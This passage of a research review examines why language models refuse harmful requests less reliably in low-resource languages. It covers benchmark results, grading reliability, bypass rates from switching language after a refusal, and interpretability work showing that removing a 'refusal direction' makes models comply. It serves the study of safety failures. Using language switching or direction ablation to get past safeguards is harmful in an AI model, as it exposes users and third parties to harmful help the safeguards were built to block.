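### Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala

A small study, however, found lower refusal rates in four languages spoken in Nigeria than in English. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, with 14 harmful requests in each language. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Igala has about two million speakers and hardly appears in language technology research.

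With 14 requests, one response changes the refusal rate by 7 percentage points. If Gemini refused five of the 14 Igala requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%. The interval for 13 refusals out of 14 in English runs from about 69% to 99%. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The design is a bigger problem than the sample size. The English requests were direct, while many in the other languages used role-play or presented the request as history or folklore. Faruna wanted requests that a native speaker might naturally write, which is a reasonable aim and avoids translation errors. But without the same framing in the English baseline, the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of framing.

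The program that counted refusals also looked for English phrases such as "I can't". It would have counted a refusal of 20 or more words in Yoruba as harmful help, and a long but irrelevant response too. Both errors would lower the refusal rates in the four African languages much more than in English.

The study also introduces a measure of how much refusal a model loses in another language:

loss = 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English)

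For Igala this gives 1 − 0.35/0.90, or 0.61. The paper reports 0.55, the simple difference between the two rates. Its figures for the other three languages also match the simple difference.

Some of the failures were genuine. For each language, Faruna describes one response in which Gemini gave harmful content after refusing the English request. The study is therefore good evidence that such failures still happened in early 2026, but poor evidence of how often they did. Sending the same framed requests in English and having speakers of each language label the responses would give a much better estimate.

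### What developers report

Developers can test their newest models before anyone else, but the results they publish are often too general to show how a model behaves in a low-resource language. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is low-resource by the 0.1% cut-off.

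Without standing instructions from a developer, the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of these requests. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic supplies such instructions, it did so for 99.5%. Anthropic graded the responses strictly, and many that it counted as failures refused the explicit request but went on to give related practical details, often while discouraging the activity. The test also left out some of the additional safeguards that protect the model in normal use.

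Each figure combines all seven languages, so a low score in one could go unnoticed. The model without instructions averaged 94.7%. If every language had the same number of requests and six had perfect scores, the seventh would have scored 63%. By the same calculation, the lowest possible score in any one language on claude.ai is about 97%. There is no sign that Claude scores as low as 63% in any language, but the 94.7% average doesn't rule it out.

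In their 2025 survey of multilingual safety research, Yong and colleagues reanalysed test scores for ten languages and found that Vicuna, an open model from 2023, gave harmless responses 69% of the time on average but only 18% of the time in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (86% compared with 82%), but a lower score in its worst language (63% compared with 70%). Yong and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score in its worst language alongside its average.

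Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a change of less than 0.2 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro on an automated safety test "across multiple languages". This figure does not show how often either model failed, or in which languages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and from adversarial testing, but this comparison does not show whether the improvement is the same in English and Yoruba.

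### Results by language and model

The table covers only single requests. The studies used different sets of requests and grading methods, so each result is best compared with the one beside it from the same study. None of the studies tested Quechua or Māori.

| Language | Model (year) | Result | Comparison in the same study | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | GPT-4 (2023) | 53% harmful | English: 1% | Yong and colleagues |
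| Guarani | GPT-4 (2023) | 16% harmful | English: 1% | Yong and colleagues |
| Bengali | GPT-4 (2023) | 13% harmful | English: 1% | Deng and colleagues |
| Swahili | GPT-4 (2023) | 6% harmful | English: 1% | Deng and colleagues |
| isiZulu | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 17% harmful | English: lower | Marx and Dunaiski |
| isiZulu | Six other commercial models (2024–2025) | 10% harmful or less | English: lower | Marx and Dunaiski |
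| Bengali, Swahili and Javanese | GPT-5.2 (2025) | 0.2 points less harmful help | High-resource languages | Lee and colleagues |
| Bengali, Swahili and Javanese | Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 8.8 points more harmful help | High-resource languages | Lee and colleagues |
| Yoruba | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | About 55% refused | English: about 90% refused | Faruna |
| Igala | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | About 35% refused | English: about 90% refused | Faruna |
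| Seven languages, none low-resource | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 94.7% harmless | No figures by language | Anthropic |

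## What the measured gap in refusals consists of

A harmful response rate measures how often a model gave harmful help, but not why. In 2023, GPT-4's rate was lower in Hmong than in isiZulu because so many of its Hmong responses were unclear. Excluding unclear responses, the rate was about 85% in Hmong and 76% in isiZulu. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether the unclear responses came from mistranslated requests or from GPT-4's weak command of the languages.

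The measured refusal rate depends on at least five things: how reliably the model refuses, how difficult the requests are, how good the translations are, whether the model understands them, and whether the grader labels the responses correctly. Any of the last four can make the gap between languages look larger or smaller than it is.

### A formula with separate terms

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these causes with item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. They sent the 315 MultiJail requests, in ten languages, to 16 commercial models from five developers. Most models ran at four sampling settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses.

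Their formula for the probability of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at 0 and approaches 100% as x grows.

| Term | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How reliably the model responds safely in English | Model |
| δ | How much that reliability changes in another language | Model and language |
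| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
| γ | Extra difficulty shared by all requests in a language | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of one request in one language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose α is 1, θ is 0.9 and the request is fairly easy, with a β of −2. The difference is 2.9, so the model fails 5% of the time in English. If δ is 0 in another language but γ and τ add up to 0.8, the difference falls to 2.1 and the failure rate rises to 11%.

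With a harder request, where β is 0, the same 0.8 of added difficulty from the language raises the failure rate from 29% to 48%, a gap of 19 percentage points instead of 6. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different gaps if one used harder requests.

The formula needs a fixed point for comparing languages, because a general rise in difficulty could count either towards γ or towards the τ of every request. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 requests whose difficulty changed least between languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero. Including τ raised the formula's score for predicting held-out results from 0.89 to 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5, so the request-specific differences are more than noise.

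However, the terms describe patterns in the results, and a high value of one term can have several causes. A mistranslation can raise τ, but so can safety training that covers a topic only in English. If every developer neglected Javanese in safety training, the resulting failures would raise γ, even if the language itself were not difficult.

### Models that do worst in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. One model can have four configurations, so this count overstates how many models are involved. When the team kept one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models.

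The difference was large for Grok, which gave harmful help with 22.0% of requests in English but 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. It probably mattered little in practice for DeepSeek, whose overall rate was only about 3%. GPT models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok might seem safer in these languages only because it understands them less well. To check, the team used a language model to flag responses that showed a failure to understand the language, which made up 4.0% of Grok's responses in Javanese and under 2% in Swahili and Bengali. Excluding these raises the Javanese rate to 16.1%, still well below English. The check was lenient because it accepted any response that engaged with the content, even one that misread the request. But the team also read 300 examples from the models that did worst in English and found detailed help in English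 alongside short refusals in low-resource languages.

On XSafety, another set of requests, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. Compared with MultiJail, this group lost eight Grok configurations and gained eight GPT configurations. The reversal, which nobody has yet explained, is therefore not limited to MultiJail, but which models show it varies with the set of requests. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports a similar split on a third set, where English was among the least safe languages for Claude Sonnet but the safest for open models.

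### Mistranslated and harmless requests

Native speakers translated MultiJail, but the translations still contain errors. Zhang and colleagues had other native speakers rate all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66.

Translation quality had little to do with the request-specific gaps overall. Its correlation with τ was about −0.10, so it explained about 1% of the variation. A few severe errors did matter, and six of the translations with the most extreme values of τ were badly wrong. In one Bengali translation, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up, and in another, illegal drugs became medicine.

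The milder wording probably made models less likely to refuse, so errors of this kind inflate the measured gap. But even if these errors made all six requests always produce harmful help, they would add only 0.6 percentage points to the average rate across the three languages. Other translation errors reduce the measured gap, because a model cannot give useful help with an unintelligible request. Marx and Dunaiski believe this is why their machine-translated conversations succeeded less often in isiZulu and isiXhosa.

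An accurate translation can also weaken a request. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of τ and thought that 12 involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch. Some mentioned American institutions, such as the FBI, and a few sounded less threatening in the other language. Because there were so few examples, Zhang and colleagues treat such mismatches only as a plausible cause.

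Some of the requests were not harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English originals as benign or mostly harmless, such as a question about how to stop criminals from using one's card details. A good answer to such a question is safe in any language. If none of the 45 led to harmful help, a gap of 10 points on the other 270 requests would shrink to 8.6 points on the full set.

Other requests measure a model's ability instead of its safety. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 100 requests, a quarter of which asked for copyrighted text. A model that cannot reproduce the text in Yoruba passes this part even if it would not have refused. On the remaining 75 requests, none of the model's responses in English were unsafe, compared with 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

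### Incomprehension that looks like safety

*The Language Barrier* (2024) measures relevance separately and reports that GPT-4 gave relevant responses in 80% of cases in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones.

A model with very poor command of a language can get a perfect safety score. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that, before any fine-tuning in Hausa, appeared to refuse all 500 harmful Hausa requests. An LLM judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the request. The model was also unhelpful with 74.4% of harmless requests.

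*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's harmful response rate was 12 percentage points higher in Nigerian Pidgin than in English but 23 points lower in Yoruba. The paper attributes the low Yoruba rate to poor comprehension. The model probably understood Pidgin better because Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English. GPT-4o Mini's rate, by contrast, rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba.

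*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem across 16 models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. GPT-4.1 labelled each response as harmful help, a refusal or a deflection, which neither helps nor explicitly refuses. The table compares English with the average of these languages, excluding isiXhosa.

| Model | Refused: English | Refused: African | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Deflected: English | Deflected: African |
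|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 18% | 40% | 38% | 4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 83% | 6% | 9% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 43% | 14% | 33% | 5% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 80% | 11% | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 54% | 2% | 2% | 22% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 72% | 79% | 23% | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| Average of 16 models | 78.1% | 62.7% | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

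On average, refusals fell by 15.4 points, while harmful responses rose by only 1.4 points and deflections by 14. GPT-3.5 is the clearest case. It refused less than a third as often in the African languages, but its harmful response rate was also slightly lower.

Leaving out deflections gives an estimate of how much they hide. Harmful help then makes up 16.8% of the remaining responses in English and 21.5% in the African languages, so the gap grows from 1.4 points to 4.7. This assumes that the model would have refused the deflected requests as often as the others if it had understood them. Even after this adjustment, Claude Opus 4.8 gives harmful help less often in the African languages than in English, and Grok 4 refused more often in them, which supports the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found.

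Native speakers graded a sample of Amharic and Swahili responses from five of the models, and their labels show the same problem. Amharic looks safer by the rate of harmful help, which was 22% compared with 29% in Swahili, even though the models refused only 15% of the time in Amharic and 62% in Swahili. They deflected 63% of the time in Amharic and 9% in Swahili. Akinode and colleagues suspect that the large number of tokens Amharic needs is part of the cause.

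Deflections also became more common for harmless requests, which a model has no safety reason to avoid answering. Claude Opus 4.8 deflected 16% of these in English and 39% in Yoruba. But poor understanding of the language can't explain every deflection, because Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of harmful requests in English, which it understands well. Perhaps it gave safe answers without explicitly refusing.

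It is less clear whether models give more harmful help when they understand requests better. Grok 3 deflected about 50% of one set of Amharic requests and gave harmful help with 13%, while its successor, Grok 4.3, deflected 27% and gave harmful help with 18%. However, when Akinode and colleagues mixed English into requests in the African languages, deflections fell and the average harmful response rate also fell, by 1 to 8 points, in all six models in their breakdown. The English words may have helped the models recognise harm as well as follow the request.

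### How the choice of requests changes the gap

Akinode and colleagues used four sets of harmful requests. The first contains 100 existing English requests in human-checked translations. For the second, native speakers adapted these to African settings by adding local names and institutions. For the third, people in Nigeria wrote 343 new requests in English, which native speakers of each language then translated and adapted. The fourth mixes English into the new requests.

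The table gives harmful response rates for the first three sets, first in English and then averaged over all seven African languages.

| Model | Existing requests, translated | Adapted to African settings | Newly written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 22% → 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% → 32% | 17% → 38% | 23% → 30% |
| GPT-4o | 3% → 15% | 23% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% → 3% | 7% → 11% | 9% → 13% |
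| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 4% | 11% → 8% | 20% → 12% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that local references make models more vulnerable and that translated tests underestimate the risk. The higher rates in the second and third sets support this, but the rates rose in English too, often by more than in the African languages. DeepSeek 3.2 gave harmful help with about a fifth of the requests in African languages in every set. The gap between those languages and English disappeared because its English responses got worse.

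Selection probably explains part of the rise in English. The team discarded any newly written request that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the remaining ones were already difficult in English. This hides the gap. Marx and Dunaiski's results have the same problem because they selected conversations that had worked in English. The first set was not filtered this way, but English versions of its requests have been public for years, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them in English. That would make the gap larger on this set than on unfamiliar requests.

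The largest gap in a single language was in the first set, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help with 2% of requests in English and 58% in Yoruba. GPT-5.2 did so with 1% in English and 8% in Yoruba.

### Whether LLM judges can grade the responses

All of these rates depend on the grader. To check GPT-4.1's labels, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six languages label the same responses, 1,500 in total, and took the majority label. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's label matched the majority's. Random choice among the three labels would match about 33% of the time.

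| Language | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% |
| Hausa | 70% |
| Chichewa | 66% |
| Yoruba | 61% |
| Igbo | 58% |
| Amharic | 57% |

Newer judges did only slightly better. Gemini 3.5 agreed with the speakers 70% of the time on average and Claude Opus 5 68%, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1.

The speakers seem to have found more harmful help than the judge, GPT-4.1, did. They labelled 26% of GPT-5.2's responses as harmful. GPT-4.1's figure for the same six languages was 9% across the three sets and 13% on the newly written requests, its highest for any set. However, the speakers saw only 50 requests, which may have been harder than average. They also did not label English responses, so their results don't show whether the judge missed more harm in the African languages than in English.

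Zhang and colleagues report much higher agreement. On 300 responses, GPT-5.2 agreed with two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time on whether a response was safe. The task was easier because it had two labels instead of three and most responses were safe. Native speakers took part for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the evaluators read responses in the other languages through Google Translate.

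The choice of judge affected the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-4o mini's harmful response rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, a change as large as many gaps between languages. Among three LLM judges, pairs disagreed on about 16% of responses in Javanese and 10% in English.

Grading errors can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model gives harmful help with 5% of requests in both English and Yoruba. If a judge mislabels 2% of both the harmful and the safe responses in English, it will report a rate of about 7%. If it mislabels 10% of both in Yoruba, it will report 14%, because most responses are safe and so most of its mistakes are safe responses labelled harmful. A judge that mainly overlooks harmful help in Yoruba would instead report too low a rate. Such errors matter more in small samples. In the test of Llama 3.1 8B, a Yoruba rate of 24% on one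 group of requests rests on six responses that no Yoruba speaker checked.

Translating responses into English before grading does not always help. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares harm labels for original answers and for translations from two systems. For Igbo, the labels agreed only 74% to 83% of the time. But *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures the drawbacks of safety training in different languages, found almost no average change when a judge graded English translations instead of the originals. The effect may depend on the language and on what the judge has to decide.

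*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, recommends LLM judges as a starting point but describes human checks as still necessary, particularly where the harm is subtle. In that exercise, the human label overrode the LLM judge's when the two disagreed. By this measure, safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English.

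### A study of 79 languages

The broadest study, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It counted only requests that a model had answered safely in English. The share of these that led to an unsafe response in another language, which Migone calls the bypass rate, averaged 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

This method keeps requests that already fail in English from counting as failures of translation. It also produces a different quantity from the gap between two harmful response rates. Suppose a model answers 100 requests in English and in another language, with these results:

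| | Harmful in the other language | Safe in the other language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in English | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Safe in English | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The harmful response rate is 20% in English and 16% in the other language, so the model is safer in the other language by 4 percentage points. But the bypass rate is 15%, because 12 of the 80 requests that were handled safely in English got harmful responses in the other language. The bypass rate leaves out the 16 requests that became safe in the other language and can never be negative, so it cannot show that a model does worse in English. It is still useful because it measures how often an attacker would succeed by switching language after a refusal.

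Chance also contributes to the measured gap. If a model gave harmful help at random with 10% of requests in every language, it would give harmful help in a second language with about 10% of the requests it had answered safely in English. It would do so with about as many of them on a second attempt in English. Zhang and colleagues found that models respond less consistently in low-resource languages, so a fair test needs repeated attempts in both languages.

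Bypass rates were highest in certain language families, which were broadly the same across the ten models. Migone warns that this ordering is confounded with translation quality, because the languages where models seemed least safe also tended to be those where the translation had failed. But the ordering differed somewhat between models, and those differences remained after every control Migone applied, so faulty translations alone cannot explain all the results.

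Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells language data and so has a commercial interest in the subject (Welo Data, 2026). The company's earlier article on its research, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), presents the failures as a predictable result of developing models mainly in English. The later paper's warning about translation makes that a less certain explanation of the differences between languages.

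The study also gives no reliable ranking of the models. Migone calculated the bypass rate from the same responses in three ways, which conditioned differently on safe English answers but were all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

In an invented example, model A answers 90 of 100 requests safely in English but fails on 18 of those 90 in Yoruba, a bypass rate of 20%. Model B answers 60 safely in English and fails on 15 of those, a rate of 25%, so A looks safer. But the two rates are based on different sets of requests, and only 55 requests are in both. Of those 55, A fails on 14 in Yoruba and B on 12, so the rates become 25% for A and 22% for B, and B looks safer.

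## How refusal works inside a model and where it fails

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba that it refuses in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it but not refused. The response can look the same either way, so researchers study the numbers the model computes before it answers.

### Calculating a refusal direction

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each list. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions.

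*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed how to find a direction in this space that controls refusal. Researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, record the activations at one layer near the end of each request, and average them for each group. The refusal direction is the difference:

r = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

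Dividing r by its length gives v, which has the same direction and a length of 1. The score of a new request x is the projection of its activations, h(x), onto v:

s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. Two harmless English requests at (0, 1) and (2, 1) have an average of (1, 1), and two harmful ones at (3, 5) and (5, 5) have an average of (4, 5). The difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the results of applying this direction to requests in English and two invented languages.

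| Request | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| English, harmless | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| English, harmful | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| English, harmful | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Language A, harmless | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Language A, harmful | (2, 2.5) | 3.2 |
| Language B, harmless | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Language B, harmful | (1, 1.5) | 1.8 |

If the model refuses requests that score above 4, it answers the harmful request in both invented languages. In language A, the harmful request scores well above the harmless one, so the activations contain information about harm, but the score is too low to cause a refusal. In language B, the harmful request scores slightly lower than the harmless one, so any threshold that refused it would also refuse the harmless one. Real models have no single explicit threshold, but the same distinction applies to them.

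The 2024 paper reports that removing the direction from models' activations stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), argues that refusal involves more than one direction.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

Models refuse nearly all harmful requests in English, so a direction calculated from the difference between the two groups may represent harm, the coming refusal, or both.

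Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, calculated the harm and refusal directions separately in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the main Indian languages. They found the harm direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, and the refusal direction by comparing responses that refused with responses that complied. They then measured how closely directions matched using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

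In the middle of the network, the English harm direction had a similarity of about 0.90 with those in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The harm and refusal directions were almost perpendicular at every layer, with similarities of at most 0.10. They are still connected, because strengthening the harm signal while the model wrote its response made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones.

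Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised components, called experts. In the middle of the network, English and each Indian language shared five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm, but in the last layer they shared at most two. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this drop could explain why a harm signal common to all the languages produces refusals in some and not in others.

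Sarvam-30B may share its harm signal between languages more than most models do. Its developers built it for Indian languages, and it writes out its reasoning before answering, mostly in the Latin alphabet even when the request is in one of those languages.

### A shared direction with weaker separation

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction is the same in different languages. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages to create the PolyRefuse dataset, then tested several open models on it. Removing the English direction made the models comply with most harmful requests in all 14 languages. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai had nearly the same effect, and the directions in different languages were roughly parallel.

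The team attributes weaker refusals outside English to the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests being closer together in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares the distance between two groups of points with the spread within each. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
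|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Every model scores highest in English for separating harmful from harmless requests, but the scores do not show which other languages are less safe. Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, although it separated harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba. Other results support the explanation more directly. The activations of harmful requests that the models answered lay between those of harmless requests and those of refused requests. Shifting them towards the activations of refused requests made the models refuse nearly all of the requests they had answered.

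Yoruba is the only one of the 14 languages with very little text. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to languages in which the model already refuses reliably and warn that their findings may not hold for languages with extremely little data.

### Evidence that models detect harm but do not refuse

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, expanded PolyRefuse to 23 languages, six of them low-resource (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba). They used the same three models as in the table above and calculated one direction for each from ten high-resource languages.

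The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. To test whether the models still detected the harm, researchers calculated the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing). The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above 0.5 even for the weakest.

Harmful requests in low-resource languages also tended to have lower scores, as in language A above. When the team raised the scores artificially, the models refused more often, but low-resource languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones.

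The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic. The model refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether a request was harmful. Yet a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, trained mainly on high-resource languages with 64 Amharic examples added, labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests as harmful.

Failing to act on a harm signal does not explain every case. The team tested a repair it proposes, which raises the scores of requests that the classifier labels as harmful. Among the failures that remained, the classifier had caught the request but the model still answered in 68% of cases for Qwen, 50% for Llama and 6% for Gemma. In nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures, then, the classifier had missed the harm.

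The fall in refusals may also overstate the safety problem. The LLM judge counted garbled and irrelevant responses as non-refusals, so some of the fall probably comes from the poor comprehension that Akinode and colleagues measured separately.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They looked for neurons, the individual units within a layer, that contribute to refusing harmful requests, and traced how these connect across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, languages that shared more of these connections with English had lower harmful response rates. Disabling the shared connections in Qwen3-8B raised its average harmful response rate on MultiJail from 44% to 79%, while disabling the same number of random connections made almost no difference. The team infers that harmful requests in other languages often fail to reach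 the parts of the model that produce refusals. But languages that a model handles better may also share more connections with English, so the correlation across languages does not prove that shared connections cause safer responses.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

The harmless requests in PolyRefuse come from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset that the Waikato team also used. They differ from the harmful requests in subject and style, so a high AUC may partly reflect those differences. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that a classifier using only length had an AUC of 0.69 on similar data.

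A harder test used XSTest, a set that includes harmless requests resembling harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Classifiers were trained on a model's activations in English and then applied to machine translations in nine other languages. The table shows the classifiers' AUC for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Similar harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
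| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed nearly the same pattern. The harm signal that Aziz and colleagues found may therefore be fairly crude. It might separate a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe, but not a harmful question about weapons from a harmless one.

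Translation errors could account for some of the drop. Balani and Panda found that the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and 0.02 in Vietnamese, although requests in the two languages survived translation back into English about equally well. Translation errors could still explain some of this gap, because mistranslating a single word would barely change a score based on overlapping text but could turn a harmful request into a harmless one. It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from a shortage of training text. Once Balani and Panda accounted for translation quality and tokens per word, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect, though nine languages are too few to rule one out.

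### The English signal in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) argue against a universal representation of harm. They created LoDNA, a set of requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English requests, then wrote versions adapted to local culture.

The team measured how much of the English refusal direction appears in each language:

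retained signal = (r · d) / (r · r) × 100%

Here r is the English refusal direction before scaling, and d is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in the other language. If r is (3, 4), as in the example above, and d is (4, −2.5), then r · d is 2 and r · r is 25, so the retained signal is 8%. The two groups are almost as far apart as in English (4.7 compared with 5), but mostly along a different direction. A model can therefore still tell the groups apart when the percentage is low.

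The table shows the retained signal for the corrected translations at layer 16. A negative value means harmful requests had a lower average score than harmless ones.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and half are negative. Swahili in Llama is a clear exception. The culturally adapted requests gave similar results.

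Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts but do not connect them to refusal. They infer the encoding from how similarly the translated and adapted requests differed from the harmless average, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both. If the harmless requests differed from the harmful ones in subject or style, the two differences would be similar whether or not the model had encoded harm.

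The team also did not measure the retained signal in a language where refusals work well, such as German, so it is hard to judge how low 10% is. They describe their evidence as correlational and warn that tokenisers split Amharic into very small pieces, which may have distorted the measurements.

Measuring at a single layer can also miss similarities between refusal directions in different languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. At layer 30, where the English direction was measured, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it. The match was closest around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. These results come from one model and machine-translated requests, which Ivanova checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

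### Script, mixed languages and translationese

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested whether the form of a request changes how refusal fails. It paired 385 harmful English requests with harmless ones of the same structure and length, then made four versions of each in 18 languages: a plain translation, a mixture with English, a version in a different script, and a version translated back and forth to imitate translationese. It grouped the languages into four tiers, from most text to least.

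| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guarani, Javanese |

The study used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. It counted all coherent responses that were not refusals as harmful, including irrelevant ones, so its figures are best read as non-refusal rates. For plain translations, Llama's average rate was about 8% in tier 1 and over 70% in tiers 3 and 4.

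Translationese raised the rate further in several languages with a moderate amount of text. Aya's rate rose from 14% to 51% for Korean, and Llama's rose from 15% to 48% for Hindi. The paper suggests that the changed wording weakens the harm signal. But repeated translation may also have made some requests less harmful, which would make refusal less likely.

Converting text to Latin letters had very different effects in Korean and Yoruba. For converted Korean, the rate was 98% in Aya and 99% in Llama. For Yoruba, Qwen's rate fell from 75% to zero. The paper attributes this contrast to script, but Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should have changed little. Such a large fall suggests a problem with the conversion or the grading.

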